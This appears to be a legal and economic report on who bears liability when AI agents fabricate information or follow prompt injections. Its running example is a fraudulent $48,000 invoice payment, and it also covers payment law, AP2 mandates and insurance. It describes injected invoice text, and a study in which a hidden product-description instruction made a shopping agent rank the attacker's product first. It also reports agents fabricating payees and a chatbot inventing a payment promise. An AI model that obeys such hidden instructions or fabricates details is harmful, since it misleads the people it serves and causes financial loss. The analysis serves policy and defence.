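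In a preliminary ruling that June, a Munich court looked more closely at where a false statement came from. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to scams. RIMPA's *German Court Rules Google Can Be Held Liable for AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) reports that the claims were absent from the original search results, and that the court blamed Google's system for misinterpreting and combining sources. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a disclaimer asking users to verify the information didn't protect Google, which plans to appeal. If an outsider had planted the accusation on a web page, Google could have argued that it was only repeating someone else's claim, but the ruling leaves open whether that would have worked.

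In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the provider. A user named Liang received false information from a general-purpose chatbot, which then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in that court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise, City News Service reports. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the court also found the provider had taken reasonable care by using common industry methods to improve accuracy and warning users about errors. Reports date the ruling to December 2025 or January 2026, and Gowling WLG, a law firm, writes that neither side appealed.

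Different national laws explain part of the contrast, but the defendants also had different roles. Air Canada and the clinic used chatbots to speak about their own businesses, whereas the Chinese developer offered a general tool. Deployers may therefore find it harder than providers to avoid liability for a fabrication, although the Munich ruling went against a provider.

*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security, argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. An outsider harmed by the AI agent would then have an obvious defendant, but the rule wouldn't necessarily shield the provider from liability. A US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that the software acted as the employers' agent, so Workday itself could be liable.

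### The defence that California removed

California has now put part of *Moffatt*'s reasoning into statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known by its bill number, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused a harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute leaves all other defences in place. A defendant can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), the text is this explicit because two business groups feared that courts would read the ban as excluding all evidence about an AI system. Amendments in September 2025 clarified what defendants could still argue. The analysis found no defendant who had succeeded with the forbidden argument.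 The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

AB 316 affects the two versions of the invoice differently. In version A, the provider can't use the weak defense that the reader agent acted on its own when it made up the number. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, or that the manufacturer should have checked the number. In version B, the provider still has a stronger and more obvious defense. It can blame the attacker, who is a person whose fault a court can consider. The statute creates no new liability, so the manufacturer would still have to prove its claim.

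### The EU's rules on defective products

European product law deals with the attacker more directly. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which is still the deadline for member states to pass the necessary laws. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial modification can bring them under the new one.

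None of this would help the manufacturer recover its $48,000, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death or injury, for damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss of data that isn't used professionally. They can also claim for income lost because of an injury, but not for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell agents under their own brand, which will be liable for injuries but not for purely financial losses.

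The patient who received the wrong dose could claim compensation under the directive. Software is a product under the new rules, even when it runs in the cloud, and the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was not at fault. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect, and courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide this.

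Under Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the maker of a defective product owes full compensation even if a third party's act helped cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the amount, for instance if the victim carelessly failed to install an update.

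Under the new rules, an injured outsider would receive compensation whatever the cause, but the patient would first have to show a defect. A provider could argue that a single successful injection doesn't prove a defect, because the public can't expect an agent to resist every attack. It could make the same argument about a single invented dose. No court has decided how low the failure rate has to be, because the new rules don't yet apply to any product.

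A provider might also argue that the directive doesn't cover information. Its preamble excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and a wrong dose is arguably information. The patient could reply that the harm came from software that misread a prescription and caused a pharmacy to act on the error. That reply seems stronger for an agent that acts than for a chatbot whose answer a person reads and follows.

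Other defences look weak for both hallucination and prompt injection. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but both problems are well known. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, and a contract can't remove the patient's rights. The directive also makes the cause easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

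If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. The one that pays can then seek a share from the others under national law. A small software company can avoid a claim for a share if its contract with the company that built its software into a product says so, but it remains liable to the patient.

Claims for financial loss stay under national contract and negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have introduced a presumption of fault in some cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and centre-right members answered that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act regulates how companies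 build and use AI, and doesn't give a business in the manufacturer's position a claim for its financial loss.

### When agents choose one another

All these rules are easier to apply when a person has decided which agents will work together. Srinivasan considers a case in which one company's orchestrator picks a second company's agent during a task, and that agent then calls a third company's agent. No human chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan argues that this strains three legal doctrines.

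Product liability rules for finished products and their component parts assume that the parts are fixed in advance. If the orchestrator chooses a sub-agent at run time, a court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified.

The EU directive has a similar gap. A maker is liable for a defective component if it integrated the component itself, or authorised or consented to the integration. But under the directive's preamble, a maker doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. The developer of an orchestrator that can connect to any agent might therefore avoid liability for a sub-agent the orchestrator selected. The patient would then have to claim against that sub-agent's provider.

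Employer liability makes a company pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, generally even if it never authorised them. Srinivasan overstates the requirement by arguing that a principal must have authorised the agent's specific actions. He or she also argues that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies. The harder problem is deciding whose "employee" a sub-agent is when another company's software gave it the work. Courts might also treat the sub-agent's provider as an independent contractor, whose wrongs a client usually doesn't have to pay for.

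Gabison and Xian describe two kinds of liability that avoid some of this difficulty. A company that carelessly selects an agent can be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then picks others, the company's failure to control those choices is more likely to count as negligent supervision. The company is liable for its own carelessness, so nobody has to decide whether the sub-agent was its employee. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the stakes, and they would expect more for an agent that orders building materials for a library than for one that books a holiday. On this reasoning, a manufacturer that lets an orchestrator recruit payment agents should supervise it closely.

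Rules on joint wrongdoers let a victim sue several companies together, but Srinivasan points out that a court needs records to work out what each company contributed. Still, missing records don't always help the defendants. Gabison and Xian write that courts may impose joint liability and, when a system is too opaque to examine, may also infer carelessness from the harm itself.

Srinivasan also writes that AB 316 doesn't specify which of several companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. But the statute seems to remove that defence for every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. It has no rule for dividing the loss among them.

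Others think existing law can adapt. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents call for targeted changes to negligence and product liability law, not an overhaul. He compares the problem of causation with medical malpractice, where courts already handle uncertainty about how treatment affected a patient's recovery.

Srinivasan makes three proposals:

- **Logs at every handoff** would record which agent acted, the instructions it received, its output, and who developed it.
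- **A common identity standard** would link every agent to a verified developer.
- **Explicit rules for dividing liability** could make all the developers jointly liable, divide the loss in proportion to fault, or presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

The proposed logs would show which agent introduced the wrong account number. But the list doesn't include the outside documents that an agent reads. Legislators would need to add those documents for the logs to show whether version A or version B occurred.

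A presumption against the orchestrator's developer would make it easy for victims to know whom to sue. But Gabison and Xian warn that if only the orchestrator's side is liable, nobody has an incentive to improve the sub-agents. The developer would therefore need a practical way to recover money from a sub-agent's provider, which again depends on the records.

### Who should pay for hallucinations

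Economists approach liability through incentives. A common principle is to place it on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For hallucinations, that may be the developer, who can make the system more accurate, or the user, who can check its output.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this choice. An expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, must choose between a safe option and a risky one that may seriously harm a client. An AI system recommends one of them. With probability ρ, its information is reliable and the recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and the recommendation has a 50% chance of being correct. The expert can pay to check for a hallucination, and the developer can spend money to raise ρ.

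If the expert is liable, the expert has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert may check too little. Let q be the chance that the risky option is harmful. The share of the AI's recommendations to take the risk that come from hallucinations is then

share = ((1 − ρ) / 2) / (ρ(1 − q) + (1 − ρ) / 2)

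Suppose the risky option earns the expert $1,000 but causes $48,000 of harm one time in ten. Without reliable advice, its expected harm is $4,800, so avoiding it saves $3,800 on average. A check costs $50 and catches half of all hallucinations. At ρ = 0.9, hallucinations account for 5.8% of the recommendations to take the risk, and a check saves about $110 on average (0.5 × 0.058 × $3,800). A liable expert would therefore pay for it. At ρ = 0.99, the share falls to 0.56% and a check saves only about $11, so even a liable expert would not pay for one.

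De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best liability rule can change as AI improves. Making the user liable is worthwhile only if it leads to useful checks. Once the technology is accurate enough to do without them, developer liability works better because it encourages further improvement. Before then, better AI may cause users to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile for society. Better human checking can also reduce the developer's investment in accuracy.

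Another option is to make the developer liable only if the user carried out the required checks. This would keep both parties careful, but courts would need reliable evidence that the checks took place.

The model has one developer, one expert and no attacker, so it fits version A better than version B. In version B, the value of checking may stay high even as the AI improves, because the attacker chooses which payments to target. For the invoice, though, the cheapest precaution in both versions is to compare the account number with past payments.

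### The invoice with one company and with three

Suppose first that the manufacturer runs all four agents itself, using a model from an outside provider. It still owes the supplier $48,000 in both versions, because paying a stranger doesn't settle the debt. Its only likely argument against the supplier arises in version B, if the supplier's poor security let someone tamper with the invoice.

The manufacturer can also claim the money back from the person who withdrew it. That person received a mistaken payment in version A and the proceeds of fraud in version B, and generally has to return the money in both. The claim is worth little if the person has disappeared.

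A claim against the model's provider would depend mostly on the contract. Common-law courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses between businesses, and software contracts often limit what a provider must pay. The provider could also point out that the manufacturer paid a new account number without checking it against its own records. The manufacturer skipped that check in both versions, so it may well bear most of the loss in either, unless payment rules or insurance shift it.

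The cause matters more if three outside firms run the agents, for example with one reading the invoices, another running the orchestrator and the checking agent, and a third making the payments.

In version A, the reading firm's agent introduced the error, and the firm has no attacker to blame. In version B, the firm can argue that a criminal caused the loss. The manufacturer would reply that the firm's whole job is to read documents from outsiders, so its service included protecting against hidden text. That reply is strong, but the firm could still win by showing that it took every reasonable precaution.

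The coordinating firm approved an account number that didn't match the supplier's earlier invoices. In both the fabricated and the injected case, its liability depends on whether it had those invoices and had agreed to check them. The payment firm sent the money as instructed, so it is probably the least exposed to liability unless it had promised to verify the recipient.

| Question | Version A | Version B | How settled |
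|---|---|---|---|
| Does the manufacturer still owe the supplier? | Yes | Yes, unless the supplier's carelessness shifts the loss | Largely settled, except for the supplier's carelessness |
| Can a company blame the AI's autonomy? | No | No | Settled by statute in California; courts elsewhere have rejected similar arguments |
| Can the reading firm blame an outsider? | There is none | Yes, but it should have expected such attacks | The principle is settled, its use for injections is argued |
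| Does the EU directive cover the $48,000? | No | No | Settled |
| Would it excuse the maker of a defective agent that injured a patient? | There is no attacker to blame | The attacker's act is no excuse | Settled in the text, but what counts as a defect is argued |
| How do the three firms share the loss? | The reading firm probably pays more | The reading firm may argue for a smaller share | Argued, unless their contracts decide it |

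The manufacturer can settle much of this in its contracts before anything goes wrong. They could name the firm that must confirm new account numbers, require the reading firm to keep every invoice, and state who pays if an attacker can't be found. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators, according to PYMNTS. An injured patient would therefore still have a claim, however the contracts split the $48,000 among the three firms.

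## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment

The manufacturer could also ask its bank to return the $48,000. Under US payment law, the bank's obligation to do so depends mainly on whether the customer authorised the transfer, and much less on who was careless. The rules differ for consumer and business accounts. The manufacturer paid from a business account, but most of the recent disputes about agents concern consumers.

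### When a consumer's agent pays the wrong person

Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits what a consumer can lose to an "unauthorized" transfer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. The limit is generally $500 if the consumer reports it later but within 60 days of the bank statement.

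The rule has an exception for anyone the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access. The exception lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies it even when the person exceeds the consumer's instructions. If someone lends a friend a debit card to withdraw $50 and the friend withdraws $500, the account holder bears the whole loss.

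Suppose a woman gives an agent her bank login and asks it to pay a plumber $600. The agent makes up the account number and pays a stranger. The exception probably applies, so she bears the loss. It doesn't fit perfectly, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. But the company that runs the agent is an organisation, and she gave it her login. If a court instead treated the agent as software she was using, it would probably find that she had initiated the transfer herself.

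She could also argue that the transfer was "incorrect," another kind of error that banks must correct under Regulation E. The bank would answer that it sent the money to the recipient specified in the order.

Now suppose the plumber's bill contained hidden text from an outsider, and the agent followed it and paid the outsider's account. The consumer has a better argument that this payment was unauthorised, based on the CFPB's guidance on fraud. Under that guidance, if a hacker steals a consumer's login from a company she shared it with and uses it to move money, the transfer is unauthorised. The same is true if a caller tricks her into revealing the login. The guidance also covers a fraudster who hacks into a consumer's phone and pays from a mobile wallet that already holds her card details. This last example is the closest to an injection, because the fraudster exploits payment software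 that the consumer set up herself.

But the attacker who hid text in the plumber's bill never obtained her login or took over her phone. Her own agent sent the payment, and she had given it permission to use the account. The bank would compare this to a scam in which a caller persuades a consumer to send the money herself. Regulation E generally doesn't cover such a scam because the consumer initiated the transfer.

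Neither the regulation nor the FAQs, most of which date from 2021, specify who "initiates" a transfer when an outsider's text causes a consumer's agent to send it. Her case seems strongest if the hidden text caused an extra payment she never asked for, and weaker if it only changed the account number, because she had told the agent to pay that bill. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* think agents' payments could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

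A consumer's carelessness doesn't reduce her protection against unauthorised transfers. According to the CFPB, she keeps the same protection even if she writes her PIN on her card, so letting an agent read a stranger's email shouldn't reduce it either.

### What banks and card companies promise

Large US banks began restricting agents in autumn 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still share read-only data with some services. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents too. The banks also have a commercial motive, since they have told regulators that agents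 could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

A ban doesn't necessarily keep agents out, because a customer can give an agent their password. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have already detected agents inside customers' accounts.

In November, several banks changed their terms for customers who use AI agents. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers responsible for what third-party agents do with their accounts. Citi's terms also make customers responsible for security failures, such as when hackers use a login leaked by an agent's provider. The banks say they won't reverse agents' transactions, even mistaken ones. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (Wells Fargo, 2026) announces a clause on third-party AI tools that took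 effect on 24 November.

A bank can't remove a consumer's rights this way, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement that waives them. The CFPB says that a contract containing such a waiver violates the act. The effect of the new terms therefore depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Regulation E | Effect of a term that makes the consumer liable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made up a payee | Probably authorised | Little, since the consumer probably bears the loss anyway |
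| The agent followed hidden text | Unsettled | May discourage complaints, but can't make an unauthorised transfer authorised |
| Hackers stole the login from the agent's provider | Unauthorised, according to the CFPB's guidance | Probably unenforceable |

Citi's clause on stolen logins therefore looks the hardest to defend. Citi also exempts customers who use its own agents from the added liability, which gives them a reason to prefer those agents even if a competitor's are safer. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers. A day earlier, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described similar scrutiny by regulators.

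Banks have reason to worry about the volume of disputes. Backbase's *AI in banking* notes that OpenAI had about 600 million monthly users in January 2026, when the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, published its white paper, and that the number later grew towards a billion. In May, OpenAI launched a feature that connects ChatGPT to accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. A bank doesn't have to refund an authorised transfer, so Backbase, which sells software to banks, goes too far when it tells them that they are liable for agents they never built. But a bank does have to investigate promptly when a consumer reports an error, without waiting for the consumer to send more information, and it bears the cost of investigating even if it wins the dispute.

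American Express is taking on some of the risk. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes Agent Purchase Protection, which extends the company's safeguards to purchases that AI agents make. In the accompanying system, cardholders enrol, prove their identity, and set spending limits and preferred merchants in the company's app. The agent gets a substitute for the card number that works only within those limits. The company can therefore cap its exposure in advance, which a bank can't do when a customer has given an agent a password.

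Such a promise is valuable because the law on credit cards leaves a similar gap. A cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is at most $50, but a purchase by someone with actual or apparent authority to use the card doesn't count as unauthorised. The cardholder can dispute a charge if the merchant didn't deliver what it agreed to, but that doesn't help if the agent ordered the wrong shoes and the merchant delivered them.

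### Business transfers

Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The manufacturer's transfer would come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted in some form.

Under Article 4A, a business bears the loss from a payment order it authorised. It may also bear the loss from an unauthorised order if it had agreed a security procedure with its bank, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith. The business can then shift the loss back to the bank only by proving that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who had gained access to its payment systems or got the necessary information from a source it controlled.

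In version A, the manufacturer gave its payment agent the job of sending money, and the agent used the right credentials. The order was almost certainly authorised, so the manufacturer bears the loss.

In version B, the manufacturer could argue that it never authorised a payment to a thief. But it meant to pay the invoice, and its own agent placed the payment order. Even if a court found the order unauthorised, the manufacturer would have to show that the attacker hadn't gained access to its payment systems. The bank would answer that controlling the agents through hidden text counts as access. No court appears to have decided the question, but the bank has the stronger position.

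The name on the payment probably won't help either. If the order names the supplier but gives the account number ending in 9026, the bank that receives the money can generally rely on the number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), fraudsters posing as a supplier emailed Studco new bank details, and Studco sent more than $550,000 to the wrong account. A federal appeals court held that the receiving credit union wasn't liable because Studco hadn't shown that the credit union actually knew of the mismatch.

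Article 4A gives businesses one useful way to shift the loss in advance. A business and its bank can agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as holding any payment to a new account until a clerk confirms it. If the business follows the procedure but the bank doesn't, the business doesn't have to pay for a transfer to the wrong recipient that the bank would have caught by following it. Such a procedure would help the manufacturer equally in both versions.

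### Signed mandates

The rules for consumer and business payments both depend on what the customer authorised, which a bank often can't see. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to an agent.

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google introduced in 2025, is meant to supply that evidence. Its first specification, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, describes three signed records, called mandates:

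- The Intent Mandate is for purchases that the agent will make while the user is away. It can record the kinds of product, the acceptable payment methods, an expiry time, and the agent's own restatement of the request.
- The Cart Mandate is for purchases that the user approves on the spot. It records the exact items, price, delivery address and payment method. The merchant signs the cart first, as a promise to fulfil the order, and the user then signs it, typically with a key stored on a phone or other device.
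- The Payment Mandate tells the card network and the bank that issued the card that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

A digital signature makes later changes to a mandate detectable. The merchant can give the mandates to whoever decides a dispute, such as a card network, which checks whether the user approved the purchase and whether the merchant delivered it.

The specification gives six examples of disputes and the evidence that would matter in each. It presents them as a guide to how liability could be assigned, but doesn't name who pays and leaves binding rules to each payment network. The last column here is therefore an inference.

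| Dispute | Main evidence | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes a purchase and later calls it fraud | Signed Cart or Intent Mandate | User |
| The agent picks blue shoes instead of red, and the user approves the cart | Signed Cart Mandate showing the blue shoes | User |
| The agent buys something that breaks the user's instructions, without approval | Difference between the Intent Mandate and the purchase | Agent's provider, or a merchant that should have noticed |
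| The merchant doesn't deliver | Payment confirmation without proof of delivery | Merchant |
| A fraudster takes over the user's account | Records of how the user logged in and signed | Card issuer, merchant or agent's provider |
| An attacker alters the order in transit | Failed signature check | Whoever accepted the altered order |

Neither hallucination nor prompt injection has its own entry, although the specification mentions hallucination as a problem it is meant to address. Either could make an agent choose the wrong shoes, and the evidence would then depend on whether the user approved the cart. Treating the two causes alike is practical because investigators often can't tell them apart. But it is hard on users who approve a purchase based on false information. If an agent invents a claim that shoes are waterproof, the signed cart may show only the model and price. The evidence would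 then favour the merchant, and no mandate would record the false claim.

### What version 0.2 changed

The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces the three mandates with two. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent has permission to pay. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one exact purchase. For purchases made while the user is away, the user signs the open mandates in advance and the agent later signs the closed ones. The merchant and the payment companies return signed receipts.

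The biggest improvement in version 0.2 of the specification is in how the user's limits are checked. An Intent Mandate could rely on a description in ordinary language, which leaves room for argument. Version 0.2 gives every limit a defined format and a test, which must be run by ordinary software, not a language model. A purchase over a $100 limit should therefore fail before any money moves. The user must also give approval on a screen that no language model controls, because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker.

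However, version 0.2 drops the table of disputes and doesn't cover the details of resolving them or delegation from one shopping agent to another. In a chain like the manufacturer's, a mandate could therefore be valid and still contain the reader agent's error. If software prepared a mandate from the extract and a clerk signed it without looking at the invoice, the record would show that the clerk had approved a payment to the account ending in 9026.

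### Injection before the signature

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested what happens when an attacker influences the choice before anyone signs. They built a shopping system based on the first version of AP2, with four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In the main attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first.

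The agent did so in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. In six of the ten attacked trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences, such as for a particular brand. The signatures couldn't prevent this because they protect an order only after the agent has put it together.

Debi and colleagues also posed as a malicious user and tried to get other customers' data out of the agent that handles payment details. They succeeded in two of ten trials. In one case, the agent accepted a false identity without checking it again. This weakness lies more in how they built that agent than in the mandates, since ordinary software could have refused to release one customer's records to another.

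Ten trials with one small model and one request can't give a precise success rate. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The main test also measured which product came first rather than which one a person bought. A user who wanted a particular brand might notice the wrong one in the cart.

A user who doesn't notice the injection is in a worse position than before, because there is now a signed record of approval. In AP2's terms, the case is now one of a wrong item that the user approved. The mandate doesn't show that a hidden instruction put the product at the top of the list. If the user is away, the signed limits cap the loss, but the attacker can still choose the most profitable product within them.

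### Insurance

The cause of a loss matters more to an insurer than to a bank, because companies usually buy separate cover for mistakes and for crime. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when a client claims the insured company's work was faulty. Crime insurance covers money the company itself loses to theft or fraud. Cyber insurance mainly covers the costs of a security breach, such as restoring data, though many policies add some cover for fraudulent transfers.

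In version A, no fraud caused the payment, so the manufacturer's crime and cyber policies probably wouldn't cover the loss. If an outside firm ran the reader agent, the manufacturer could claim against that firm, whose professional liability insurer might pay. If the manufacturer ran the agent itself, it would have nobody to claim against except perhaps the model's provider.

Version B looks more like a crime claim, but it could still fail on the policy's wording. US courts have disagreed about whether insurance covers similar frauds on human staff. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), criminals posing as a supplier got an oil company to change the supplier's bank details. A federal appeals court held that the company's computer fraud cover didn't apply, because the criminals' email was only incidental to the loss. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a different appeals court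 ordered the insurer to cover about $834,000 that a manufacturer had sent to someone impersonating its supplier by email.

Many insurers now sell specific cover for this kind of deception. These policies often pay only if the criminal misled an employee and the company confirmed any new bank details, for example by phone. An agent isn't an employee, and nobody at the manufacturer phoned the supplier, so the claim could fail on either condition. The manufacturer would also have to prove the fraud, which would be difficult without the original invoice.

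Some insurers have started to exclude AI altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury and property damage, so they would matter more in the case of the patient who received the wrong dose than in the case of the manufacturer's $48,000.

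The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. It excludes claims that arise from any actual or alleged use of AI. If the reading firm's policy contained it, the firm would have no cover in either version, and the manufacturer would have to rely on the firm having enough money to pay.

Other insurers see a market in covering AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The insurer looks at whether performance has fallen below the level it assessed at the start, so a single wrong answer doesn't necessarily trigger a payout. This suits fabrications better than injections, because a tool's past work is a better guide to how often it will fabricate than to how often injections will occur. Even so, one invented account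 number might not be covered if the reader agent's overall accuracy hadn't changed.

The table shows who would probably bear the loss first under US rules, assuming nobody can recover the money from the recipient. Contracts and later claims between the companies could still shift the loss to someone else.

| Payment or policy | Fabrication | Injection | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer by an agent with a consumer's bank login | Consumer | Consumer or bank | Fairly clear for a fabrication, open for an injection |
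| Transfer from a business account | Business | Probably the business | Fairly clear for a fabrication, untested for an injection |
| Card purchase that the user approved | Cardholder, unless the card company promises more | Cardholder, unless the card company promises more | Depends on the card's terms and network rules |
| Card purchase outside the user's signed limits | Probably the agent's provider or the merchant | Probably the agent's provider or the merchant | Networks have to set the rules |
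| Manufacturer's crime or cyber policy | Manufacturer, because the policy probably doesn't apply | Insurer, if the wording covers a deceived agent | Depends on the policy |
| Reading firm's professional liability policy, if the firm is liable | Insurer, or the firm if the policy excludes AI | Insurer, or the firm if the policy excludes AI or fraud | Depends on the policy |
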